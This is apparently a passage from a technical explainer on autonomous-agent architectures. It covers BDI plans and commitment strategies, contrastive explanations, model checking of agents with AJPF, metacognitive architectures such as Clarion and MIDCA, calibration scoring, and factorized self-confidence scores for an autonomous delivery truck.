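- Intentions are the agent's commitments to pursuing particular desires, and it can have several at once.
- Plans are recipes of actions that the agent expects to satisfy a desire.

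A programmer normally writes the plans in advance. While the agent runs, it chooses among them and carries them out.

### The interpreter loop

AgentSpeak, a language that Rao designed for these agents, gives each plan a trigger, a condition and a body. Two plans are enough for the kitchen robot to store one dish:

```
P1:  +!stored(D) : door(closed) & holding(nothing)
         <- open(door); !stored(D).

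P2:  +!stored(D) : door(open) & on(D, counter)
         <- pick_up(D); put_in_fridge(D).
```

The trigger, +!stored(D), occurs when the robot gets a goal to store some dish D. The condition after the colon lists what the robot must believe to use the plan, and the steps come after the arrow. P1 ends by setting the same goal again, so the robot chooses a new plan once the door is open.

The program that runs these plans, called an interpreter, repeats a short loop:

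1. Take one event from the queue, such as a new goal or a changed belief.
2. Find the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event.
3. Keep the applicable plans, which are those whose condition follows from the agent's current beliefs.
4. Choose one of them and add it to the agent's intentions.
5. Carry out one step of one intention.
6. Revise the beliefs from perception and messages, which may create new events.

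Suppose the robot believes that the door is closed, that dish1 is on the counter and that its hand is empty. Someone then gives it the goal of storing dish1.

| Cycle | Event | Relevant plans | Applicable plans | Step carried out | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal: store dish1 | P1, P2 | P1 | open(door) | The door is open |
| 2 | None | – | – | !stored(dish1), which creates an event | None |
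| 3 | Goal: store dish1 | P1, P2 | P2 | pick_up(dish1) | The hand holds dish1 |
| 4 | None | – | – | put_in_fridge(dish1) | Dish1 is in the refrigerator |

After cycle 1, an engineer could read in the robot's intention that it had opened the door as part of storing dish1 and still had to store it. The intention wouldn't yet include picking up the dish, because the robot hadn't chosen how to do the rest. Bratman calls this a partial plan, and it limits how far ahead an engineer can read.

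The interpreter tests a plan's condition only when it chooses the plan. If a person shut the door between cycles 3 and 4, the robot would still follow P2 and push the dish against the closed door. The action would fail, and so would the intention, unless the programmer had written another plan for that case.

If both plans had been applicable, a typical interpreter would have taken whichever came first in the program, whereas Soar would have recorded a tie. If neither had been applicable, the goal would have failed, and the robot would have had no substate in which to work out what was missing. Despite the name, many BDI languages have no separate store of desires. A goal exists only as an event waiting for a plan or as part of an intention, so an inspector has to search both the pending events and the intentions to find the agent's goals.

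### When the goal becomes impossible

If dish1 slips off the counter and smashes before the robot reaches it, the robot's response depends on its commitment strategy. Rao and Georgeff define three strategies in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. An agent with blind commitment drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes it can succeed. An open-minded agent also drops one when it no longer has the goal.

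| What changes | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot believes dish1 is in the refrigerator | Drops the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| The robot believes dish1 is in pieces | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| The robot loses the goal because its owner cancels the request | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |

The blind robot keeps trying to store a dish that no longer exists. The other two give up, and they differ only when the goal is still possible but the robot no longer has that goal. All three strategies depend on what the robot believes, so if its camera misses the fall, even the open-minded robot keeps reaching for the dish.

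In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it can't. Rao and Georgeff would call this agent single-minded, and it gives up sooner than one they would call blind. Because the names can mislead, an inspector needs to know the exact condition under which an agent drops a goal.

In a real program that condition may be spread over several plans. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses a BDI language called Gwendolen, in which an agent keeps trying to reach an achievement goal until it believes it has succeeded. These goals behave like blind commitments by default, but a programmer can write a plan that drops one. The paper's simulated motorway car has the goal of being in the leftmost lane, as the British highway code requires,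 and one of its plans drops that goal when the car starts to overtake. Some designs also store obligations, which affect whether the agent keeps a goal.

### Answering "why did you do that?"

An engineer can use an agent's stored beliefs and goals to explain its actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an early method by Harbers and colleagues that logs the agent's past mental states and actions. When someone asks about an action, the method selects the logged beliefs and goals that explain it. The review suggests using this in training, where trainees could discover their false assumptions about a simulated character by seeing what it actually believed.

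*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends a more general method that Winikoff and colleagues published earlier. People tend to explain their own choices by mentioning beliefs, desires and what psychologists call valuings, which are preferences for one option over another. The method searches the agent's program for all three. It arranges the goals and plans as a tree, with the main goal at the top and single actions at the bottom, and collects the conditions and choices that led to the action being explained.

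In his example, an agent that wants coffee has three options. Kitchen coffee is free but poor and needs a staff card, a colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office if she is there, and a shop sells good coffee for money. The agent fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the method returns six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
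- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Most of this is irrelevant to someone who only wondered why the agent hadn't borrowed a card. Winikoff's extension therefore answers contrastive questions, such as "why did you do X instead of F?", and leaves out factors that X and F share, such as wanting kitchen coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" is then just that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once full answers had more than ten factors.

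Unlike Debrief, the system that explained the simulated pilots' decisions, Winikoff's method doesn't need to rerun anything, because the tree already contains the conditions for each choice. But the preferences in its answers are less reliable than the beliefs. If the agent could have bought coffee from the shop but went to the kitchen, the basic method explains this as a preference for kitchen coffee. An AgentSpeak agent that takes the first applicable plan, however, might have gone to the kitchen only because that plan came first in the file. Winikoff's trees have a separate label for ordered choices, which avoids this mistake if the designer applies it correctly.

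He then tested whether the explanations help people. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. Of the 161 people who responded, he excluded those who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust disagreed, leaving 104 for analysis.

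Contrastive explanations scored higher on trust than full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Both differences were statistically significant. In side-by-side comparisons, however, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. Participants given contrastive explanations reported better understanding in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance more than a fifth of the time.

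Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. He also notes that in a pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation compared using a spatula with throwing the pancake in the air, an alternative that participants may never have considered.

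But more trust may not be the right measure. Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, so losing confidence in them was a mistake, whereas losing confidence in a faulty agent would have been an improvement. The participants also rated their own understanding and didn't have to predict what the agent would do next.

### Running every path

An explanation covers one decision that the agent has already made. Model checking covers decisions it hasn't made yet, by exploring every path a program could take and testing whether some property holds on all of them. Dennis and colleagues use a tool called AJPF, which extends Java PathFinder, a system that can save the state of a running program, follow one branch and come back to try the others. They proceed as follows:

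1. They list everything that can enter the agent's beliefs from outside, such as sensor reports and messages.
2. They replace the outside world with a test environment that can supply any combination of the listed inputs each time the agent acts.
3. AJPF runs the agent's own code and follows every combination.
4. Along each path, AJPF tests the property.

A property can refer to the agent's mental state as well as to its actions. AJPF counts an agent as believing something if it follows from the agent's stored beliefs, and as intending something if it is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it. With □ for "always", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", a kitchen robot that never intends to store a dish while believing the door is jammed would satisfy:

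□ ¬(I stored(dish1) ∧ B door(jammed))

A blindly committed robot would fail this test if the door jammed halfway through the job. A single-minded robot could pass if it realised that the jammed door made the goal impossible and dropped the intention before AJPF next checked the property.

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to a program for satellites in low Earth orbit, which a ground station can contact for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. Each satellite must take up a position in a formation using three thrusters, each with two fuel lines, and can switch lines if one breaks. They checked, among other properties, that a satellite that always receives a flight plan when it requests one eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. AJPF confirmed this after exploring 16,609 states in 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds on a laptop. When they left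 out thruster failures, checking similar properties required exploring only 33 states and took 10 seconds.

The developers had already tested the satellite program on physical models and in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures. Model checking revealed cases those tests had missed, such as a thruster that reported a fault again after the satellite had repaired it. The developers had to write extra plans to handle these cases.

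Platoons, in which cars drive close together in a convoy, are a harder case. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) proved that a car that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to join. The agent checks took around 12 hours, and checking a whole platoon this way was infeasible. So they built a simpler model of a leader and three followers by hand, without beliefs or intentions, and used another tool to check properties that involved timing, each in less than three seconds. AJPF checked the same code that drove the car in simulation, but the faster results hold for that code only if the hand-built model matches it.

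The proof also covers a simplified agent, which leaves out two procedures for dealing with delayed communication, one that keeps the platoon together safely and one that dissolves it. Kamali and colleagues omitted them because AJPF couldn't verify any property with them included. The omission is serious because a car's decisions could matter most during a delay.

The later *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) reused the car's program with only minor changes and didn't have to verify the earlier properties again. Engineers still choose BDI agents partly because these agents can be checked. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as a reason for putting one in charge of a robot's high-level decisions. It also suggests translating the checked properties into ordinary language so that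 people without training in logic can compare them with what the system is supposed to do.

### Outside the proof

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method proves only that an agent never believes something bad is happening, or never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, whereas a conventional safety proof would try to establish that nothing bad ever happens. For their simulated car, they proved that whenever it accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. A separate calculation supplies that belief, and if the calculation is wrong, the car can cause a crash without violating the proven property.

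One of their examples shows how many assumptions it takes to draw a conclusion about the world from a proof about an agent's beliefs. A robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it has seen the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors are accurate, that its motors take it where it believes it is and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other. The advantage of their approach is that each assumption appears as a separate line in the argument, so an engineer can question or test it. They would like to replace "the sensors are accurate" with a probability, but their 2013 results don't include one.

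The test environment can produce inputs that don't make sense together, so AJPF explored cases such as the driver braking and accelerating at the same time. This is cautious, since a broken sensor could report both, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each new input. For one property of the satellite, the full version was too large to check, so the researchers included failures of only one of the three thrusters.

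AJPF can prove that an agent follows its plans without violating a property, but it doesn't improve the plans people write, and someone still has to decide which properties matter. If nobody thinks to require that a car leave room for cyclists, a car that doesn't leave room can still pass verification. The basic BDI design has no learning mechanism, so the program that runs is the same one AJPF checked. If an engineer adds learning, a new plan can invalidate the proof. Dennis and colleagues suggest that agents might one day check new plans against their safety constraints before using them.

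People also have to translate each property into logic correctly. Dennis and colleagues set out to check that the satellites' leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions. Their printed formula rules out only the belief that a satellite is on the left, in the middle and on the right at once, so it would still hold if the leader believed it had assigned a satellite to just the left and the middle. This may be a misprint, because the neighbouring formula uses "or" where this one has "and". But if AJPF checked the printed version, the run, which covered 1,563 states and took 11 minutes, established a weaker property than the one stated in English.

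Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that behaviour alone can't establish whether an agent is trustworthy, because trustworthiness also depends on how the agent uses its knowledge to make decisions. He objects that current studies judge such properties by behaviour. AJPF partly answers this objection because it tests beliefs and intentions directly. It can also express his distinction between goals an agent must always respect, such as avoiding collisions, and goals it drops once reached, such as parking.

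Sifakis asks for more than AJPF can test, though. He wants an agent to act intentionally, understand the norms that govern it and answer for what it does, and he thinks no current AI system meets these conditions. In AJPF, an intention is only a goal with a plan attached, which the two-plan kitchen robot already has. Sifakis also wants agents to fail only about once in 100 million hours on safety-critical tasks, but a proof that assumes accurate sensors gives no failure rate for the whole system. Modern agents, including those that combine BDI programs with language models, use neural networks to interpret unstructured input such as images and text. Sifakis considers linking this input to the structured data in an agent's memory one of the main unsolved problems, and AJPF's proofs assume that this link works.

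## How an architecture represents its own confidence

Confidence is an agent's estimate of how likely a particular answer, memory or action is to be correct, usually given as a number between 0 and 1. Beliefs in a BDI language such as AgentSpeak don't include this estimate. The belief that the refrigerator door is open, for example, is either present or absent. An estimate of whether a robot can clear a whole kitchen is a competence estimate, because it covers more than a single answer or step.

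### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the kitchen robot says where ten foods belong, gives its confidence in each answer and gets six right. Its confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct. Measuring calibration takes far more than ten answers, but ten are enough to show the arithmetic.

The Brier score measures how far an agent's confidence is from what happened. For each answer, take the difference between the confidence, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then square the differences and average them:

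Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

A perfect score is 0. If the robot always reports a confidence of 0.9, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong answer adds 0.81. Six right answers and four wrong ones add up to 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33. If it always reports 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for a total of 2.40 and a score of 0.24.

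Always saying 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The robot could have produced the number by counting its past successes, without considering the foods. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability, which statisticians call discrimination.

| Confidence when right (6 answers) | Confidence when wrong (4 answers) | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? | Brier score |
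|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | No | No | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | No | Yes | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The robot in the third row is badly overconfident when it is wrong, and it scores worse than the second robot, which always reports 0.6. But a rule that rechecked every answer below 0.9 would catch all four of the third robot's errors. An engineer could also correct its confidence values by replacing 0.85 with something much lower. Replacing the second robot's 0.6 would not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because it reports the same value for both.

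### Monitoring and control

An agent that produces such numbers, or acts on them, is doing a simple kind of metacognition, which means monitoring and reasoning about its own cognition. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, give the example of a person with a word on the tip of their tongue who notices the feeling (monitoring), then stops searching and describes the thing in other words (control).

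In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed that metacognitive processes connect two levels. The object level does the task. The meta level contains a model of the object level, receives information from it and sends commands back. Some architectures build the meta level as a separate layer. In others, the ordinary decision cycle performs the same functions, using information about both the agent and the task.

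### Clarion: confidence as relative strength

Clarion is an architecture with a separate metacognitive subsystem, which Sun, Zhang and Mathews (2005), in *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture*, use to simulate people's confidence. The subsystem has a monitoring buffer that contains the strengths of the conclusions the agent is considering. It also contains each conclusion's relative strength, which is its own strength divided by the total:

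RSᵢ = Sᵢ / (sum of Sⱼ over all the conclusions j)

If "refrigerator" has a strength of 0.8 and "cupboard" 0.2, the relative strength of "refrigerator" is 0.8. If the agent then thinks of "freezer" and "counter", at 0.5 each, the total rises to 2.0 and the relative strength of "refrigerator" falls to 0.4, although the support for it hasn't changed. In the simulation, the agent reports a conclusion only if its relative strength is above 0.5.

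Sun and colleagues wanted to reproduce Janet Metcalfe's odd finding, published in 1986, that people solving a puzzle felt "warmer" before giving a wrong answer than before giving a right one. Metcalfe gave 134 psychology students a story containing a puzzle. Every ten seconds they wrote down how warm they felt, from 0 for no idea to 10 for certainty. Of those who finished, 43 got the right answer and 44 a wrong one. The difference in warmth between the two groups was statistically significant for the last rating and for the last two together, but not for the last three (p = 0.09).

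Metcalfe proposed that students who thought of several plausible answers felt unsure but compared them and often chose well, while students who thought of only one felt sure and were often wrong. To simulate this, Sun and colleagues gave some simulated students fewer rules than others for linking events in the story to possible answers. Final warmth averaged 3.327 for simulated students with the right answer and 5.241 for those with a wrong one.

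This shows that Metcalfe's explanation can produce the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that her students reasoned this way, because the modellers decided who would have few rules. Under the formula, an agent that has thought of only one answer divides that answer's strength by itself and gets a relative strength of 1, however weak the answer is. Relative strength therefore measures how little competition an answer has from the others the agent has considered, and in this task having little competition went with being wrong. Like the confidence of the thermostat beside the lamp, it can be read and it affects behaviour, but it isn't the probability of being right.

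A separate metacognitive layer isn't necessarily readable. Sun and colleagues argue that human metacognition is partly implicit, citing work that suggests people choose strategies without deliberating. Each of Clarion's subsystems, including the metacognitive one, therefore has a lower level of neural networks, whose units generally have no individual meaning.

### MIDCA: checking each step of thinking

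MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, monitors its reasoning without a numerical confidence score. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes a lower cycle that perceives the world, interprets it, checks its goals, commits to new ones, plans and acts. After each phase, an upper cycle examines a trace of what the lower cycle did. The trace records seven things, including the agent's current goal, its plan, any mismatch it has found between the world and its expectations, and any explanation it has generated.

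The upper cycle compares the trace with expectations about thinking. Each expectation specifies a process and what should be in memory before and after it. For example, if memory contains a goal before planning, it should contain a plan afterwards. If planning ends without a plan, the upper cycle looks for the cause.

The worked example is a gardening agent that has to kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones:

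1. The agent sprays an invasive plant and also kills the native plant next to it, because its model of spraying leaves out the effect on neighbouring squares.
2. The lower cycle detects that a native plant has died but can't explain it.
3. The upper cycle detects that the expected explanation is missing.
4. It retrieves a stored pattern that fits: the agent has just sprayed, no other gardener is nearby, and so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete.
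5. It adopts the goal of learning a better model. A learning program then works out from past failures which neighbouring plants die, and MIDCA adds those effects to the spray action.

Step 5 makes the monitoring more than a record. In discussing MIDCA, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* argues that a log or evaluator only supplies information for metacognition until the agent can use the resulting diagnosis to select a different reasoning process while it runs.

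Cox and colleagues tested the gardener on a 10-by-10 grid, generating 100 random gardens for each number of goals from 1 to 20. They ran these 2,000 trials twice, first with three native plants for every invasive one and then with three for every two. They compared MIDCA with a standard planning agent that sprayed every invasive plant regardless of its neighbours. MIDCA achieved more of its goals in both experiments, but its lead was smaller in the second, where Cox and colleagues say fewer native plants happened to be next to invasive ones.

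The standard agent, however, couldn't learn or reject a harmful goal. An agent that corrected its spray model after each accident, without an upper cycle, might have done as well. Cox and colleagues consider that comparison problematic because they count deliberate learning towards a goal as metacognition. But under that definition, the experiment can't separate the benefit of monitoring one's thinking from the benefit of learning that herbicide spreads.

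### Metacognition in the ordinary cycle

Laird and colleagues propose an extension of the Common Model in which the same rules, memories and learning mechanisms handle both metacognition and other reasoning, without a separate layer. The two differ only in subject. Metacognition starts when an entry about the agent's own processing, such as a record of a failed retrieval, appears in working memory. It ends when the agent's reasoning no longer depends on such entries.

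The first is the process-state buffer, which every module would have, including procedural and working memory. Besides success, failure and confidence, it could contain part of an answer, such as its first letter, or a feeling of knowing, which is the sense that an answer is in memory even though it hasn't been retrieved. The perception module's buffer could contain a signal of surprise or of failure to recognise part of a scene.

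The second addition is episodic memory, which is needed because process-state buffers cover only the present moment. An agent can use it to reconstruct a sequence of its earlier reasoning and look for choices to avoid or repeat. The third addition is a way to represent hypothetical past or future states. These have to resemble the current state closely enough for the agent's ordinary rules to apply, but they also need a mark that stops the agent from confusing them with reality.

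Existing architectures already have much of this:

| | Soar | Sigma | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status information in module buffers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An entry when the agent can't select an action | Yes, a substate | Yes, a substate | No |
| An assessment of how desirable the situation is | No | Something similar | No |
| Separate episodic memory | Yes | No | No |
| Hypothetical states | In substates | In substates | In slots that programmers reserve for them |

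Sigma and ACT-R have a single declarative memory that does part of the work of an episodic one.

In the proposal, other modules can't examine the contents of long-term memory. An agent can reason only about what is in working memory, so it can't search its rules for a faulty one, which some layered designs allow. Laird and colleagues accept that this rules out complete self-knowledge, but they expect the restriction to allow efficient processing and a memory that fits neural models of how people remember.

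An agent that can't read its own rules can partly make up for this by creating a hypothetical state, letting the rules run and observing what it would do, much as Debrief did with the simulated pilots. It can also learn about itself from the results of its actions, from what others tell it and from psychology books.

### "Uncommon but familiar"

One of their examples shows how an agent could use process-state buffers as evidence. The agent is playing Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, and is looking for a word that fits the letters it has:

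1. Semantic memory returns "tripe", and its process-state buffer indicates that the word is uncommon.
2. The agent searches episodic memory for a time when "tripe" was a Wordle answer. It finds no particular occasion, perhaps because hundreds of past games interfere with each other, but the buffer indicates that the word is very familiar.
3. The agent reasons that an uncommon word would hardly be so familiar unless it had been an answer before.
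4. It discards "tripe" and returns to the puzzle.

Neither signal is a measure of confidence about Wordle. The agent can infer "probably an old answer" from "uncommon" and "familiar" only because it knows where it meets rare words. If it had read "tripe" in a recipe the night before, it would wrongly infer that the word was probably an old answer. The paper by Laird and colleagues is a proposal without an experiment, so it doesn't measure how often such an inference would be right.

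It is still unclear whether a unified design works better than a layered one. Nolte and colleagues reviewed 36 architectures that store records of their own processing and found no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing them. Many designers had drawn ideas from human psychology instead of building on earlier systems. Cox and colleagues, who built a separate layer, acknowledge that metacognition doesn't computationally require one. They also warn that an agent short of time may waste it by reasoning about its reasoning. This applies to a unified agent too, because each cycle it spends on its own thinking is unavailable for its task.

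A layer like MIDCA's keeps the agent's diagnoses of itself in one place, which helps an inspector. In a unified agent, entries about its own thinking are mixed with entries about objects such as plates and doors, and one faulty rule could cause errors in both the agent's work and its checks on that work. But anything a unified agent concludes about itself has to pass through working memory, where an engineer can read it.

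### Testing the feeling of knowing

Psychologists measured the feeling of knowing long before anyone proposed a buffer for it. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, on items that people couldn't recall. Participants' feelings of knowing predicted fairly accurately whether they would later recognise an item.

Koriat (1993), in *How do we know that we know?*, argues from three experiments that the feeling of knowing comes from whatever relevant information the attempt to remember brings to mind, correct or not, rather than from a direct view of what is in memory. The feeling is usually accurate because a search that turns up a lot has usually found something real, but many wrong details can produce it too. The Wordle agent similarly judges its memory by what a search happens to return.

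A feeling of knowing is useful for deciding how long to keep searching memory. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a mathematical model of this. The model predicts that people recall strong memories quickly, but search longer before giving up when the feeling of knowing is strong. It assumes better monitoring than people probably have, because a familiar question can strengthen the feeling without making the answer easier to recall.

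*Functional Interactions between Memory and Recognition Judgments* (Li, Derbinsky and Laird, 2012) adds a recognition signal to Soar, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent has come across something before. An earlier ACT-R model counted something as recognised if retrieval succeeded, but that signal arrives too late to help the agent decide whether to search its memory.

Soar can produce the signal with little extra computation because its memories already keep the necessary data. To search quickly, semantic memory counts how often each feature occurs, so a count above zero means that the feature has occurred before. Episodic memory keeps an index of the structures that have appeared in working memory, so it recognises a feature only in a structure where it has appeared before. If you see your butcher on a bus, the face is familiar but the setting is wrong. In Soar, semantic memory would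 recognise the face but episodic memory wouldn't, so the agent could infer from the two signals that it was seeing something familiar in a new context.

The agent had to choose the right dictionary meaning of words in sentences, such as "ran" in "ran the race" and "ran the code". It saw 91,046 words, of which 17,196 were distinct. It searched a memory only if that memory recognised the word, and it received the correct meaning after each answer. Li and colleagues report that recognition reduced the number of searches without making the agent's answers worse.

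That is evidence that a simple signal about memory can save effort, but not evidence about confidence in answers, because "ran" is just as familiar in semantic memory when the only meaning the agent has stored is the wrong one. The signal is also more reliable when it is a "no" than when it is a "yes", because Li and colleagues designed it to resemble human recognition, which rarely misses something in memory but more often gives a false alarm. A "no" is therefore a good reason not to search, but a search after a "yes" may still fail.

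How much false alarms matter depends on what the agent does next. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, cites a system that flags possible errors when a language model turns mathematical problems into equations. Only 48.8% of its flags are correct, yet the system as a whole gets 87.7% of the problems right. It passes flagged cases to a more powerful model, so a false alarm only adds one call to that model. For the Wordle agent, a false alarm could mean discarding the answer to the puzzle. An agent may also detect its errors accurately but do no better because it has no way to find the right answer. Shakarian finds that researchers have made the most progress on detecting errors and have done very little on using such signals to decide how much effort a problem deserves.

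## How an agent estimates its own competence

A competence estimate covers a whole task and depends on a standard that somebody has set. An agent can be justifiably confident about every step and still be unlikely to do the whole task well. Suppose a kitchen robot has a 95% chance of moving any one dish into the refrigerator without dropping it. If the drops are independent, its chance of moving twenty dishes without dropping any is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If its owner accepts one broken dish, the chance of success rises to about 74%.

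Except in simple cases, an agent can rarely estimate its chance of completing a task by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps. A robot that drops a dish may be able to pick it up and try again, or the dish may break and leave pieces in the robot's way during later steps. Some agents therefore simulate the whole task in advance, while others learn from a supervisor's reactions. Researchers have also asked language models to state their probability of success.

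### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) describes a framework in which an autonomous vehicle computes several scores of its fitness for a task and reports them to a supervisor. In an earlier approach, experts had to enter such scores by hand for each kind of situation. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full framework, using the example of a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher can send the truck or cancel the run, but doesn't know how the truck's software works.

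The truck plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each result and a reward for it. In the example, the truck receives 1,000 for arriving, −1,000 if the gang catches it and −100 for every other time step. A solver is the algorithm that turns this model into a policy, which specifies an action for each state. The framework scores five factors:

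| Factor | Question | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the user's intent | Did the agent turn the user's instructions into the right goals? | The instructions, and the rewards and other parts of the model derived from them |
| Model and data validity | Is the agent's model close enough to the real world? | The model's predictions and the agent's observations |
| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | The rewards from the agent's policy and from a reference solver's |
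| Expected outcomes | Does the policy lead to acceptable results? | Simulated results and the evaluator's minimum |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts suggest? | Records of similar tasks, including other agents' |

The score for expected outcomes uses a ratio that investment analysts also use to compare portfolios. Let z be the return, which is the total reward from one run. The agent simulates its policy many times to estimate f(z), the probability density of the returns, and the evaluator chooses z*, the lowest acceptable return. The ratio is:

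UPM/LPM = ∫ (z − z*) f(z) dz, for z above z*, divided by ∫ (z* − z) f(z) dz, for z below z*

The top of the fraction, the upper partial moment (UPM), is the average gain over the standard, with every run below the standard counted as zero. The bottom, the lower partial moment (LPM), is the average shortfall, with every run above the standard counted as zero. A second formula puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1:

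score = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

The constant k sets how steeply the score changes around 0, and is 1 in the calculations below.

Suppose the simulations give returns of 4, 8, 12, 14 and 20, all equally likely. Against a standard of 10, the gains are 2, 4 and 10, which add up to 16, and the shortfalls are 6 and 2, which add up to 8. The ratio is 2, whether computed from totals or averages, so the score is 1/3. Against a standard of 14, the only gain is 6, and the shortfalls of 10, 6 and 2 add up to 18. The ratio falls to 1/3 and the score to −1/2. The agent, its policy and the roads are the same in both cases, so the drop is due entirely to the evaluator's higher standard.

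Neither score is a probability of success. The agent has a 60% chance of meeting the standard of 10, but its score is 0.33. With k at 1, the score is positive whenever the average return is above the standard, even if rare runs end in disaster. An agent that beats the standard by 2 in 99% of runs and falls short by 100 in the other 1% also scores about 0.33. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. One alternative they discuss counts only how often runs fall above or below the standard. This suits tasks that either succeed or fail, but it ignores the size of a failure.

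The evaluator's standard also makes up for two weaknesses in the agent's own numbers. A solver normally maximises the average return, which doesn't show how widely the results vary. Engineers also adjust rewards until the agent behaves well, so a return of 400 may mean nothing to a dispatcher. A standard of 0 is easier to interpret because, with the rewards above, the truck meets it by arriving within ten steps.

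### The delivery simulations

In one typical case, the truck's software simulated 10,000 runs, and the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its goal, so the score was negative. The policy was optimal for that model, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the task. Israelsen and colleagues then tried three road networks with 1,000 simulated runs each. The score was −1 where the truck couldn't escape, still negative where few routes led to the goal, and positive where several did.

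They also stopped the solver early on the easiest network. Every simulated return was below zero, and the score fell to −1, as it had on the network with no escape. The score was accurate for the unfinished policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the score might think the road network was the problem. The solver-quality factor exists partly to show whether the low score comes from the solver or the network.

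The obvious test of a solver is to compare its policy with the best possible one. But if the truck could compute the best policy, it wouldn't need an approximate solver. The framework uses a surrogate model instead, which is a cheap stand-in that predicts how well a better solver would have done:

1. Before deployment, engineers choose a trusted solver that can use more time and computing power than the truck has.
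2. They run it on many training tasks and simulate its policies to find the distribution of returns on each.
3. They train the surrogate to predict that distribution from features of the task, such as the number of intersections and how reliably the truck goes where it steers.
4. Before a delivery, the agent simulates the policy from its own solver and compares the returns with the surrogate's prediction.

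The comparison depends on how much the two distributions overlap, which one has the higher average, and how large the difference is relative to the range of returns in training. A gap between average returns of 1 and 2 is trivial if returns run from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the truck's solver matches the trusted one. (The printed formula subtracts the averages in the wrong order, which would give the worse solver the higher score. Anyone implementing it should reverse the sign.)

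Israelsen and colleagues tested this with solvers that simulate possible moves up to a set number of steps ahead. On a network with 13 intersections, the trusted solver looked nine steps ahead. Solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well, while those that looked one to three steps ahead did much worse. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and only the solvers that looked 22 and 28 steps ahead matched it. A truck may therefore plan well in a small town but badly in a larger one with the same software. Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the larger network, a solver that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, perhaps because solvers that looked slightly further detected the approaching gang and lost reward by delaying.

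Those two tests compared the solvers directly. For later tests, the researchers used a surrogate trained on 341 randomly generated networks. In one test, a solver that looked three steps ahead scored slightly above 1 when the truck went where it steered only 25% of the time, and slightly below 1 when it did so 75% of the time. Scores above 1 are possible because the trusted solver isn't perfect.

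### Whether the scores help a dispatcher

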